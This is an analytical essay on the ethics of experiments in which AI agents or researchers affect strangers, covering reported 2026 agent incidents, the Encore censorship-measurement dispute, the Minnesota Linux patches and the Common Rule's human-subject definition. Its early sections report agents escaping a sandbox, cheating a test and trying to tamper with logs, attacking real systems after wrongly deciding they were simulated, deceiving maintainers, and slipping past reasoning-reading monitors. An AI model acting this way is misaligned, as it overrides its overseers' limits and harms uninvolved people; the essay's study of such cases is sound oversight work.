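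Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and contacted the FBI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and it promised to notify the services' owners. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some earlier signals could have led the company to respond sooner.

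*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation of these agents on OpenAI's premises. Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried it out with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

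This experiment was designed to have no live access, but its package service was connected to outside systems. This kind of escape falls under what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities. But to determine what the agents could reach, a reviewer would have had to foresee a vulnerability that OpenAI itself did not know about. A reviewer could more practically ask whether the agents are capable enough to look for one, which depends on the model as well as on its access.

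### Whether the agents did as asked

Researchers disagree about who or what is to blame. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the agents did what people had asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She compares the cases to reward hacking, an old problem in machine learning in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to its goal. She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the role of the people who equipped them. Willison likewise found the attacks in AISI's test unsurprising because the institute had disabled the filters and left the network open.

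Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, the organisation behind Sharkey and colleagues' paper, sees a persistent pattern in which agents from several developers chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. The developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this but have not managed to. He nevertheless called AISI's experiment good science, apart from its lack of monitoring.

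Anthropic's first explanation was close to Mitchell's. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, partly because of experiments that restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, even when it acknowledged that harm was more likely. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

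Opus 4.7 did better, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions could therefore have prevented some of the harm, as Mitchell's explanation suggests, but would be an unreliable safeguard with Mythos 5. In a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

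AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also judged the model's behaviour in AISI's test severe.

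In a replication, a model's claim that its surroundings are simulated is true, so its behaviour may not carry over to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment anyway, because the models justify it so poorly. In August, AISI still could not say for certain when the agent had understood that it was acting on real people.

Both explanations give reviewers a reason to look at access. If people are at fault for equipping agents carelessly, a review can make them justify the access they grant. If models will go beyond their assigned tasks anyway, an instruction in a prompt is no substitute for blocking the connection. The disagreement matters more when reviewers decide which safeguards to accept. Someone who agrees with Mitchell might accept a clear statement of scope, but AISI's and Anthropic's experiments suggest that this would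 not be enough for some models.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that people have lumped together cases with different causes, and that what they shared was a lack of monitoring. Anthropic tested whether various monitors would have caught its incidents, and its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A review board therefore needs to ask what a monitor looks at and whether it can stop an action in time.

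There are still few independent findings on AISI's and Anthropic's cases. Anthropic agreed in September to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. AISI said in August that it planned a review with METR. The investigation METR has published so far concerns the OpenAI case. In October METR also released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it was based only on a risk report that Anthropic had written.

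### Internet access in AISI's later tests

After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and by 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which removes one of the conditions that led agents to go out of scope in July.

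AISI's cyber tests used to have open internet access as standard. In its incident report, AISI also committed to requiring someone to justify each grant of access, and Anthropic noted in October that open access was no longer standard in these tests. This is close to an access trigger that an organisation applies to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have likewise begun tightening their rules for outside testers. As with AI Village's approval tool, the people who decide on access belong to the organisation that wants the results.

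Anyone justifying the agents' access in the July test would have had to explain what it was for. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, and none of its planned measurements required them to write to programmers or open accounts. Stix and colleagues' advice to limit each affordance to what the task needs suggests a connection that allowed downloads from chosen sites and little else. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. OpenAI's agents escaped through a restricted connection of roughly this kind, so even a download service needs monitoring when the agents using it are trying to escape.

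## The Encore dispute over measuring censorship through strangers' browsers

In March 2014, two computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology launched Encore, a system that used the browsers of people visiting ordinary web pages to find out which sites governments were blocking. Like AISI's agents years later, Encore involved strangers on the internet without asking them. Most visitors did not know they were taking part, and in some countries a request for a forbidden site might have got them into trouble. Encore used no AI, but researchers argued for nearly two years over whether its creators should have exposed strangers to that risk, and who should have decided.

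### How Encore worked

Researchers usually need to test from inside a country to learn what its government blocks. Earlier projects asked volunteers to install special software, but few people did. Burnett and Feamster (2015) instead recruited website owners for *Encore* and took measurements through their visitors' browsers.

Browsers generally stop a web page from reading another site's data. However, they let the page display another site's images and tell it whether an image has loaded, which reveals whether the visitor can reach that site. Encore took each measurement in four steps:

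1. A website owner adds one line of code to a page.
2. When someone opens the page, the code makes their browser fetch a small task from the researchers' server.
3. The task tells the browser to load a file, such as a tiny icon, from a site that the visitor's government may block. The page hides the icon, so the visitor sees nothing.
4. The browser tells the researchers whether the file loaded.

A failed load does not prove censorship, because connections also fail for ordinary reasons. Burnett and Feamster therefore assumed that at least 70 percent of attempts to load an unblocked site would succeed. They counted a site as blocked in a region if the chance of seeing so few successes there without blocking was at most 5 percent, and if the site passed the same test elsewhere. With ten attempts, four or fewer successes would meet the 5 percent threshold. The method needed many visitors to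 give reliable results, so its design depended on involving large numbers of strangers.

Burnett and Feamster report that Encore recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries during seven months between May 2014 and January 2015. At least 1,000 measurements came from each of China and India, and more than 100 from each of Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. At least 17 website owners had installed the code, but three-quarters of the measurements came from sites that chose not to identify themselves, so the researchers did not know every page on which their experiment was running.

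At first Encore tested more than 300 addresses from a list kept by Herdict, a Harvard project that collects reports of blocked sites. The Encore section of Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* recounts that Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student at the Oxford Internet Institute, soon contacted the researchers, concerned that they were exposing people to risk without their consent. On 5 May 2014, after discussions with him, the researchers restricted Encore to a few popular sites. The published results cover only Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which many ordinary pages already contact through embedded buttons and videos.

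The seven months of published data therefore came from the safer version, but visitors' browsers had been requesting addresses from the longer lists for at least six weeks before that. Researchers also learned less from the safer version. It confirmed that China, Iran and Pakistan blocked YouTube and that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook, which researchers already knew. Burnett and Feamster acknowledge that the most interesting addresses to test may also be the most likely to get visitors into trouble.

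### Whether the requests put visitors in danger

In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a leading computer networking conference, accepted Burnett and Feamster's paper on Encore after heated debate. Narayanan and Zevenbergen's *No Encore for Encore?* summarises three objections from the committee's public review: visitors might be punished in countries without due process; most people affected by censorship would probably not agree to take part; and Encore's requests did not reflect visitors' wishes, whereas advertising trackers' requests at least notionally did.

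Both critics had some earlier involvement in this kind of research. Zevenbergen had prompted the change to Encore's design, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had supervised a master's thesis that used a similar method through online advertisements. They published their analysis in December 2015.

Burnett and Feamster conceded that nobody had reliable evidence about the risks. Zevenbergen (2015), in *Ethics in Networked Systems Research*, gives the example of someone in Beijing whose laptop, without their knowledge, keeps requesting the website of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Encore never tested a Falun Gong site, as Narayanan and Zevenbergen note, but its early list included other sites that governments might consider sensitive. Narayanan and Zevenbergen also cite Roger Dingledine of the anonymity service Tor, who saw little reprisal against people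 who only read banned material.

The Encore researchers mainly replied that browsers make similar requests all the time. An ordinary page may contact dozens of outside companies without telling the visitor, so an official who found such a request in a log could not infer that the visitor had chosen to make it. This argument resembles the Common Rule's comparison of research risks with the risks of daily life.

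Narayanan and Zevenbergen find this persuasive for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but less so for news sites. Repeated requests to a banned religious site would probably look different from a Facebook button loading in the background. The defence was therefore much weaker for the addresses Encore tested in its first weeks than for the shorter list.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen also question the comparison with advertising. Most people do not expect the tracking that advertisers do, so both advertisers and Encore arguably ignored users' expectations. If researchers may do whatever advertisers do, they risk joining what the two call an "ethical race to the bottom". An academic can have stricter obligations than an advertiser who uses the same technique.

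Burnett and Feamster weigh these risks against the value of the data. Encore could measure censorship from far more places than earlier tools, and knowing how censors work helps engineers design ways around them. Narayanan and Zevenbergen accept that the benefits were significant and conclude that researchers could mitigate the potential harms. They add that the measurements may give a biased picture, since some kinds of censorship are easier to detect than others, and that censors might respond by cutting off the internet altogether. That would harm even people who had never visited a page with Encore's code.

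They conclude that Encore broke no US statute, relying on the legal scholar Jonathan Mayer, who argued that it used browsers' intended functions, did not bypass any security protection and let people opt out. They could not be as confident about other countries, where a government might, for instance, treat the measurements as helping a foreign power map its filters. Checking the law in 170 countries would have been nearly impossible for lawyers, let alone two computer scientists. But researchers who choose to work on that scale cannot use it as an excuse for not knowing the risks.

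### Whether the researchers could have asked for consent

Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Ethical-Response Survey Report*, surveyed 99 online workers and 32 people called for jury service in Washington state about an experiment modelled on Encore. Among the online workers, 72 percent would not want someone they cared about to be included, and 52 percent thought the researchers should not be allowed to proceed. The figures for the potential jurors were 66 and 50 percent.

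As an example of clearly objectionable research, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo also asked about a notorious 1976 study in which researchers secretly watched men at urinals. Respondents were about as reluctant to have someone they cared about take part in that study as in the one modelled on Encore.

The survey has limitations. Its description mentioned "potentially-censored sites" without explaining how carefully the researchers had chosen them, and it may not have conveyed the benefits. Only 30 percent of the potential jurors who took a questionnaire returned it. All the respondents were in the United States, where they had little to fear from visiting a banned website. An activist in Iran might have been more worried about the risk, or more willing to accept it for the sake of the data.

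Burnett and Feamster gave three reasons for not seeking consent. First, they would have had to explain how browsers load files from other sites, in many languages, to people who had come to read something else. Second, with so few people likely to consent, researchers would have had to go back to relying on activists who put themselves in danger. Third, consent does not make anyone safer, because a visitor who has agreed to test a banned site can no longer truthfully say that their browser did it without their knowledge.

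This third reason is the strongest, because it concerns the visitor's safety rather than the researchers' convenience. But it depends on officials caring whether a request was deliberate. Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply that deniability may not protect anyone in a country without fair trials. The argument also works best when the risk is low. If the danger is serious, the visitor has more reason to want a choice, and the researchers have more reason not to run the test at all.

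Encore did give visitors some notice. A line at the bottom of its own website showed how many measurements visitors to the page had performed and linked to an explanation and a way to opt out. The notice probably came too late for the first measurement, since the code ran soon after the page loaded. Encore's instructions explained how other website owners could add a similar notice but did not require it.

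Narayanan and Zevenbergen conclude that the researchers could have been more transparent. They suggest a prominent banner, like those that ask about cookies, on every site that ran the code, and a plain explanation of the risks. These steps would not have amounted to informed consent, but they would have given people a better chance to leave or opt out.

Researchers continued to look for ways to involve only people who had agreed. OONI, a censorship-measurement project linked to Tor, relies on volunteers who run its software themselves. Filastò (2015), in *Ethics of Censorship Measurement*, reported that the project was discussing how best to obtain users' informed consent. A volunteer had begun drafting improvements to its warning message, and some people found parts of the wording too vague. Later that year, Feamster turned to measurements by people who had at least agreed to take part,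 asking with Jones in *Can censorship measurements be safe(r)?* (Jones and Feamster, 2015) how to reduce the risk to "users who consent."

There is still no binding rule, but recent guidance favours consent. *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, 2026), a draft written for an internet research group and not proposed as a standard, advises researchers to get informed consent from everyone their experiment may put at risk. Its main example is a test of censorship through volunteers' phones. Even when the volunteers consent, it advises researchers to consider seriously whether they could design the test differently. The draft allows researchers to presume consent to some large-scale measurements that people would expect, such as a survey of which security protocols popular web servers support. It suggests imagining how people would respond if asked, and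 the answers in Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey suggest that Encore would have done badly by that measure.

### What the review boards and the conference decided

Before the launch, Burnett and Feamster discussed Encore informally with Georgia Tech's IRB, which did not consider it human-subjects research. In July 2014 another conference, the Internet Measurement Conference, rejected an early version of their paper, mainly on ethical grounds. They went back to Georgia Tech, and in September an official of its research integrity office confirmed by email that Encore did not need review. In the email, which Schechter and Bravo-Lillo reproduce, she also asked them to remove the reference to the IRB from the project's website.

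Feamster then moved to Princeton, and SIGCOMM's programme chairs asked him to consult the board there. In February 2015 it too found that Encore was not human-subjects research. Both boards reasoned that Encore did not collect or analyse information that identified people. Narayanan and Zevenbergen conclude that Encore did not yet meet the standard definition of human-subjects research. But they doubt that its drafters foresaw a case in which the researchers' actions might lead a censor, rather than the researchers, to collect information about someone.

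SIGCOMM's committee printed a statement at the top of the published paper, which it had never done before. The statement praised the technical work but endorsed neither the method nor the experiments. The committee said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their IRBs, or if the boards had found the research unethical. It added that future guidelines should forbid experiments that expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent.

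The boards had not assessed Encore's ethics, only decided that it fell outside their remit, so the committee's observation that they "did not flag the research as unethical" is little evidence that Encore was safe. The committee's proposed principle did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the risk was appreciable. When the statement appeared in August 2015, Encore had been running for well over a year.

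Another project fell into the same gap as Encore. The Internet Measurement Conference had also rejected a paper on an experiment that tricked randomly chosen computers in China into exchanging messages with Tor, to find holes in the country's firewall. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo observed that the experiment clearly had no human subjects, because it would have given the same result if humanity had vanished as it began. But Chinese officials could have blamed the computers' owners. The two researchers wanted people with no direct interest in an experiment to review any research that could harm humans, and pointed out that conference committees usually see a study only after any harm has occurred.

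This proposal is close to an access trigger, but it requires someone to recognise the potential for harm first, a judgement that an access trigger would avoid. An access trigger alone would not have been enough in Encore's case, because the researchers repeatedly asked for a review and did not get one. A rule that requires researchers to apply must also require a board, or some other body, to consider the application.

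### From a fixed request to an agent that chooses

Encore's visitors, like people who receive an agent's emails or attacks, were strangers who bore a risk so that someone else could learn something. The main difference is that Burnett and Feamster decided beforehand exactly what each browser would do, though nobody could be sure who would open the page or how a censor would react. A reviewer could have read the code and the list of addresses, removed the dangerous ones and known that browsers would request only the rest. Zevenbergen's intervention had much the same effect.

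A reviewer would have had much less to assess before AI Village's Christmas emails, because the organisers' goal named no recipients or method and the agents chose both. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails and two recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. The agents then began designing a consent-based approach and a prototype platform that people could choose to join.

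The possible harm in this case was far smaller than in Encore, because receiving a thank-you note does not put anyone at risk of prison. But the harm was also more certain, since Rob Pike and others were plainly upset, whereas Encore may never have harmed a visitor. The organisers could say that programmers receive unsolicited email every day, just as Burnett and Feamster said that browsers contact outside sites all the time. But Pike's reaction suggests that people can be used to something and still not accept it from researchers.

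The best argument against seeking consent for Encore was that asking could endanger visitors, but asking Pike beforehand would not have endangered him. An invitation on the project's website would have reached people without unsolicited email, and the agents' own prototype suggests that this was practical. Volunteers would have taught the organisers less about how uninvolved people react, but that is a weaker reason for not asking than a visitor's safety.

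Reviewers of an agent experiment can regain some of the control they would have had over Encore. They could require a list of people the agent may contact, similar to Encore's shorter list of sites, or require a person to approve each message, as AI Village's organisers later did. Without such limits, they cannot vet the agent's actions in advance and have to consider what its access allows, which for an agent with an email account includes writing to almost anybody.

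Trial runs are also less informative with agents. After the SIGCOMM dispute, Zevenbergen helped run a workshop where 55 researchers from several disciplines discussed the ethics of network research. They recommended that people studying the internet in foreign countries try a few measurements first, then discuss the possible effects with experts on the country. Trial measurements suit a script, which makes the same kind of request in the full study. An agent that behaves well in a trial may behave differently the next day, especially if the researchers give it a new goal or a newer model. The workshop's main proposal was to replace a single decision with a continuing discussion between researchers and reviewers. This fits agents better, because reviewers can reconsider an agent's access as its behaviour changes.

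## Whether people affected by an agent count as human subjects

Two university boards declined to review Encore because it did not collect or analyse information that identified people. Whether people count as human subjects is harder to decide when agents have email accounts, because the agents write to people and their logs contain the replies. The answer depends on the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, under which a stranger can be a human subject in one experiment but not in another that treats them in exactly the same way.

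### The definition clause by clause

HHS defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses that information. A living individual is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them.

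"Research" includes testing and evaluation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a published comparison of models would normally qualify. AI Village is partly a public show, but its organisers publish findings, and under the rule demonstration programmes may include research. A company that tests an agent only to repair its own product has a stronger case for falling outside the definition. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS until 2025, considered similar claims about algorithms in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted them only where the algorithm would stay with its original data, and compared a tool meant for wider use to a new diagnostic test, whose development counts as research.

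The phrase "about whom" in the definition of a human subject can exclude people who supplied the information. Daniel Nelson, formerly of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave examples at a workshop summarised in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). Researchers who put an air sampler in a home may regard the house as the subject. A professor who interviews the directors of review boards about workload and policy may see them as sources of information about their institutions rather than as subjects.

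SACHRP thought this was a misreading, at least for private information. It considered researchers who collect pictures of faces from websites, and concluded that the drafters had not meant boards to ask whether such information was "about" each person. In an earlier version, which HHS still hosts, the committee wrote more bluntly that people whose identifiable private information is used in AI research should be considered human subjects. Neither passage covers someone who has only answered an agent's email.

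Whether someone an agent contacts counts as a human subject depends partly on the words "intervention or interaction". Interaction includes communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject, and intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes. Under the older definition, which Narayanan and Zevenbergen quote in their analysis of Encore, obtaining data in this way was enough. The current definition also requires the investigator to use, study or analyse the information. A researcher could therefore argue that an unread reply in an agent's inbox does not make its writer a subject. But researchers who run open-world evaluations learn mainly by reading logs, which contain the replies. Someone who reads an angry reply to see what the agent did next has arguably studied it.

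Information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is recording it, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily find out whose it is. Rob Pike's email address was in a public code change, so it was probably not private. A reply to an agent might be private, although the Village's emails included a notice that it published conversations by default.

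The definition joins its verbs for private information with "or", so obtaining the information is enough to meet it. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk during one of Anthropic's tests. If a federal agency had funded that test, the company's customers might have met the definition more easily than the programmers Mythos 5 lied to in AISI's test.

### Whether an agent's message is an interaction by the investigator

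A researcher who sends a questionnaire through mailing software is communicating with the recipients. An agent also chooses the recipients and the words, but the researcher gave it the account and the goal. Under the definition, interaction "includes" communication between investigator and subject, so less direct contact may also count. NC State University tells its researchers to follow its guidance on IRB applications when they use AI to interact with participants or manipulate their environment. But that guidance is written for studies with participants, so it does not settle whether an uninvited recipient becomes one.

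The argument is weaker for out-of-scope actions. AISI did not want its agent to write to programmers, and it is odd to call something the researchers would have prevented a manipulation "for research purposes". On this reading, a team that planned for its agent to email strangers would be interacting with them, but a team that never considered the possibility would not. The less careful team would therefore escape review, even though the strangers could not tell the difference.

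The Common Rule covers research that starts without planning to involve human subjects. If investigators later propose to involve them, a board must approve the change first. But this assumes that a person proposes the change, and an agent can find someone's address and write to them without anyone proposing it.

A more sensible reading would treat any contact that an agent's access made foreseeable as the investigators' own. The Village's Christmas emails would then count as interaction, since the organisers had supplied the email accounts and seen the agents use them to email strangers. After the incidents of July 2026, contact with a maintainer by an agent with open internet access would probably count too. Under this reading, access would help determine who is a human subject, but a board would still have to ask what the researchers did with the information.

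### Five strangers and two kinds of study

The same contact with an agent can make a person a subject in one study and not in another, depending on what the researchers analyse. The table gives the likely results, assuming the rule applies to the project.

| Person affected | Researchers analyse only the agent's conduct | Researchers analyse the person's response |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of an agent's email | Probably not a subject | Subject, because the reply is information obtained through communication |
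| Reviewer of an agent's app | Probably not a subject | Arguable, because a board may treat the decision as information about the company |
| Maintainer whom an agent tries to persuade | Probably not a subject | Arguable, because a board may treat the decision as information about the project |
| User who runs code an agent published | Not a subject, unless the code sends back identifiable private information | Subject, if researchers study why people run such code |
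| Owner of a probed server | Not a subject, unless the agent copies identifiable private information | Subject, if researchers study how the owner reacts |

A project can become human subjects research without anyone deciding that it should. AI Village's organisers set out to watch agents, but they also learned from the Christmas emails that people minded them more than the organisers had expected. If they had set out to measure that reaction, Pike would have been a subject, even though he would have received the same email.

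The iPhone app shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of study. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could publish an app, and part of the answer was that Apple's reviewers approved it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe a "human test" for such cases, proposed by the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel, which considers whether an experiment would still be useful if a random process had generated the data instead of a human. An app store that approved submissions at random would have shown nothing about the agent, so by this test Apple's reviewers were subjects. But a board that thinks of the reviewers as conduits would conclude that the approval was information about Apple.

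By the same test, the maintainers in AISI's experiment don't count as subjects, though Apple's reviewers do. AISI was measuring whether agents could find a protected piece of data, and the result would have been just as useful if nobody had answered the agent's messages. Yet the agent deceived the maintainers, while Apple's reviewers only did their ordinary job. Both the test and the legal definition depend on what researchers want to learn from people. Under the Common Rule, a board weighs harm only after it has decided that someone is a subject.

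### The flawed patches sent to Linux

In 2020, a review board faced a similar question about an experiment run by human researchers. Kangjie Lu's group at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a hostile contributor could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who review each one before accepting it. The group wrote patches that seemed to fix a small problem but would introduce a more serious one, and called them "hypocrite commits".

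The researchers sent five patches from two invented identities, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, though one was an ordinary bug fix. They sent the other four between 9 and 21 August 2020, and reviewers stopped all four, as the university confirmed in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

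Lu's group had not applied to the university's IRB beforehand because they did not consider the project research on people. They argued that they were studying the patching process, not individual behaviour, and that they collected no personal information. When the board considered the project, it agreed that this was not human research. The researchers called its letter an exemption, but an exempt study still has human subjects, whereas the board's finding meant that the rule did not apply to the project at all.

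The dispute escalated the following spring over patches that were not part of the experiment. On 6 April 2021, the university's researchers sent the kernel five patches from a later project. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* describes that project as an attempt to automatically identify bugs that other patches had introduced. The university later said that the five patches were poor but submitted in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, suspected another experiment, and the university was soon banned from contributing. In its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, dated 21 April 2021, the computer science department said that its leaders had learned the details of the research only that day, had suspended it, and would investigate how it had been approved.

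Two days later, the Linux Foundation and its Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, sent the university a list of demands, including a full account of the flawed patches and the withdrawal of the paper. On 24 April, the researchers apologised in an open letter. They admitted that they should have found a way to consult the community and get permission, but explained that maintainers would have watched for the patches if they had been asked. Kroah-Hartman replied in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that there was nothing more to discuss until they had met the demands. The researchers then withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

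The Technical Advisory Board went on to check every known earlier contribution by the paper's authors, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. The Board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practice, which it would write with researchers. Dealing with the four emails therefore took the kernel's developers far more time than reading them. The ban covered everyone at the university, including people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

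The university continued to hold that the project was not human-subjects research. In a comment below the LWN article, a user called tytso speculated that it had little choice, because the National Science Foundation had funded the work and might want its money back. The risk of having to repay a grant may make an institution reluctant to revise such a finding.

The board's finding is hard to defend on a clause-by-clause reading of the definition. The researchers interacted with the maintainers by writing to them. They obtained information on whether each maintainer noticed the flaw, and analysed that information for their paper. The finding therefore depends on the phrase "about whom" and on treating the process as separate from the people who carried it out. But the process consisted of maintainers reading patches, and the researchers would have learned nothing from random acceptances and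 refusals.

A board that followed Minnesota's reasoning would find it even easier to decide that an experiment like AISI's doesn't involve human subjects, since no human wrote the messages and nobody was studying the replies. Both cases might have gone differently if the question had been whether the researchers were about to send deceptive code to strangers.

### Guidance in the United States and Europe

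Neither OHRP nor any review board appears to have published a decision or guidance in 2025 or 2026 on agents that contact strangers. OHRP held a workshop on AI in research with people, summarised in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). Other discussion has mostly been about data. In *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, PRIMR, an association for people who work in research ethics, explains that much AI research escapes oversight because companies hold the data, or because the data are public or stripped of names. These reasons do not apply to an agent that writes to a named person.

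Guidance is unlikely to come soon. HHS terminated SACHRP, whose recommendations were only advisory, effective 31 March 2025. That spring, OHRP shrank to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the office's director, Molly Klote, lost her job that July after six months. She had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study provisions of the revised rule. Agencies could still act without OHRP, because the rule gives their heads the final say on whether it covers a particular activity.

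European law protects strangers through rules on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart define personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is private, so Pike's published address would count. Both laws apply to companies as well as universities, whoever pays for the research. But they govern the use of data and do not require an ethics committee to review an experiment.

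Ethics review in Europe is based largely on funders' conditions and university policy, at least outside medicine, so it depends less on a legal definition of a human subject. A British university committee can review an agent experiment if its policy allows. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, must state whether their project involves AI, separately from whether it involves human participants. This question resembles a rule requiring review when an agent gets real-world access, but it is much broader, since it covers a program that sorts photographs as well as an agent with a bank card.

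### Duties to bystanders in medical research

Medical ethicists have already asked what researchers owe to people who are not subjects. Kimmelman (2012), in *Beyond Human Subjects*, traces the narrow focus on subjects to the scandals that produced the rules. In each scandal, from the Nazi doctors' experiments to the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, scientists had abused the people they were studying. But the Tuskegee study also harmed the men's families. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) records that from 1975 the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result.

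At OHRP's workshop, Kimmelman defined bystander risk as the prospect that research activities will directly harm identifiable people who are not subjects. He excluded harm caused by the knowledge that research produces. A programmer who loses a week dealing with an agent's false identities would be a bystander in this sense, but a programmer who loses a job because agents have improved would not.

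The question became practical in 2017, when the US National Institutes of Health asked a panel whether to fund a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The panel thought the volunteers could accept the risk. It worried more about their sexual partners, fetuses and other contacts, who might catch the virus without knowing of the trial. It recommended keeping the risk to these people near zero. That was impossible while nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious, so the panel advised against going ahead.

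Several members of the panel, including Seema Shah and Kimmelman, drew general lessons in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). They found that existing rules dealt poorly with risks to bystanders. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, they recommended that funding agencies check proposals for two warning signs: a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and a contentious risk combined with uncertain benefit to society. A small group drawn from a national database of reviewers would then examine the proposal. This review trigger does not depend on finding a human subject, although someone still has to judge whether the risk is substantial.

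Shah argued at the workshop that there is no good moral distinction between bystanders and research participants who have not consented. Bystanders may even be worse off, since people who don't know about a study cannot take precautions. She thought this mattered most for unusual risks. Maintainers have routines for careless and even malicious patches, but they are less likely to be ready for an agent that responds to a warning by inventing an independent reviewer.

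It is less clear how much protection bystanders deserve. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who also sat on the Zika panel, pointed out that a near-zero risk limit would protect bystanders more than it protects subjects whose consent a board has waived, because those subjects may face minimal risk. She therefore proposed the minimal-risk limit for both groups. She also considered the standard of negligence law, which allows people to impose risks on others without consent if they behave reasonably. Applying it would mean asking whether a less risky design was available. AISI would have had trouble meeting this standard, because its agents could have downloaded their tools through a narrower connection.

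SACHRP likewise advised boards to consider risks to non-subjects only when they exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. For agents, this standard would cover malicious packages and break-ins but not most of the Village's emails, since an unwanted thank-you note is part of daily life for a well-known programmer. People who also object to the emails, as Willison does, need to argue from respect for persons, because an argument from risk would be weak.

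The committee also suggested weighing how probable, serious, foreseeable and direct a harm would be. Researchers can plausibly say they didn't foresee a harm the first time an agent does something new, but not the second time. Directness depends on whether something else intervened. Shah mentioned the legal idea of an intervening cause, meaning a person who acts between the first party and the one who suffers the harm. Even when a harm results from an agent's own choices, the researchers who connected the agent probably remain responsible, because an agent is not a person who can take over the responsibility.

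### Objections to making boards protect everyone

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher at Rutgers, agreed at OHRP's workshop that researchers should protect bystanders from significant harm, but he doubted that IRBs were the right bodies to enforce this. Research is only one source of risk to outsiders, he argued, and how a society should distribute risks is a question of political philosophy, which boards have no special competence to answer. Board members might also confuse the principles for protecting subjects with those for protecting bystanders. Boards are already overworked, and each would handle the task differently. Hausman called these considerations powerful, but asked what other institution could do the job.

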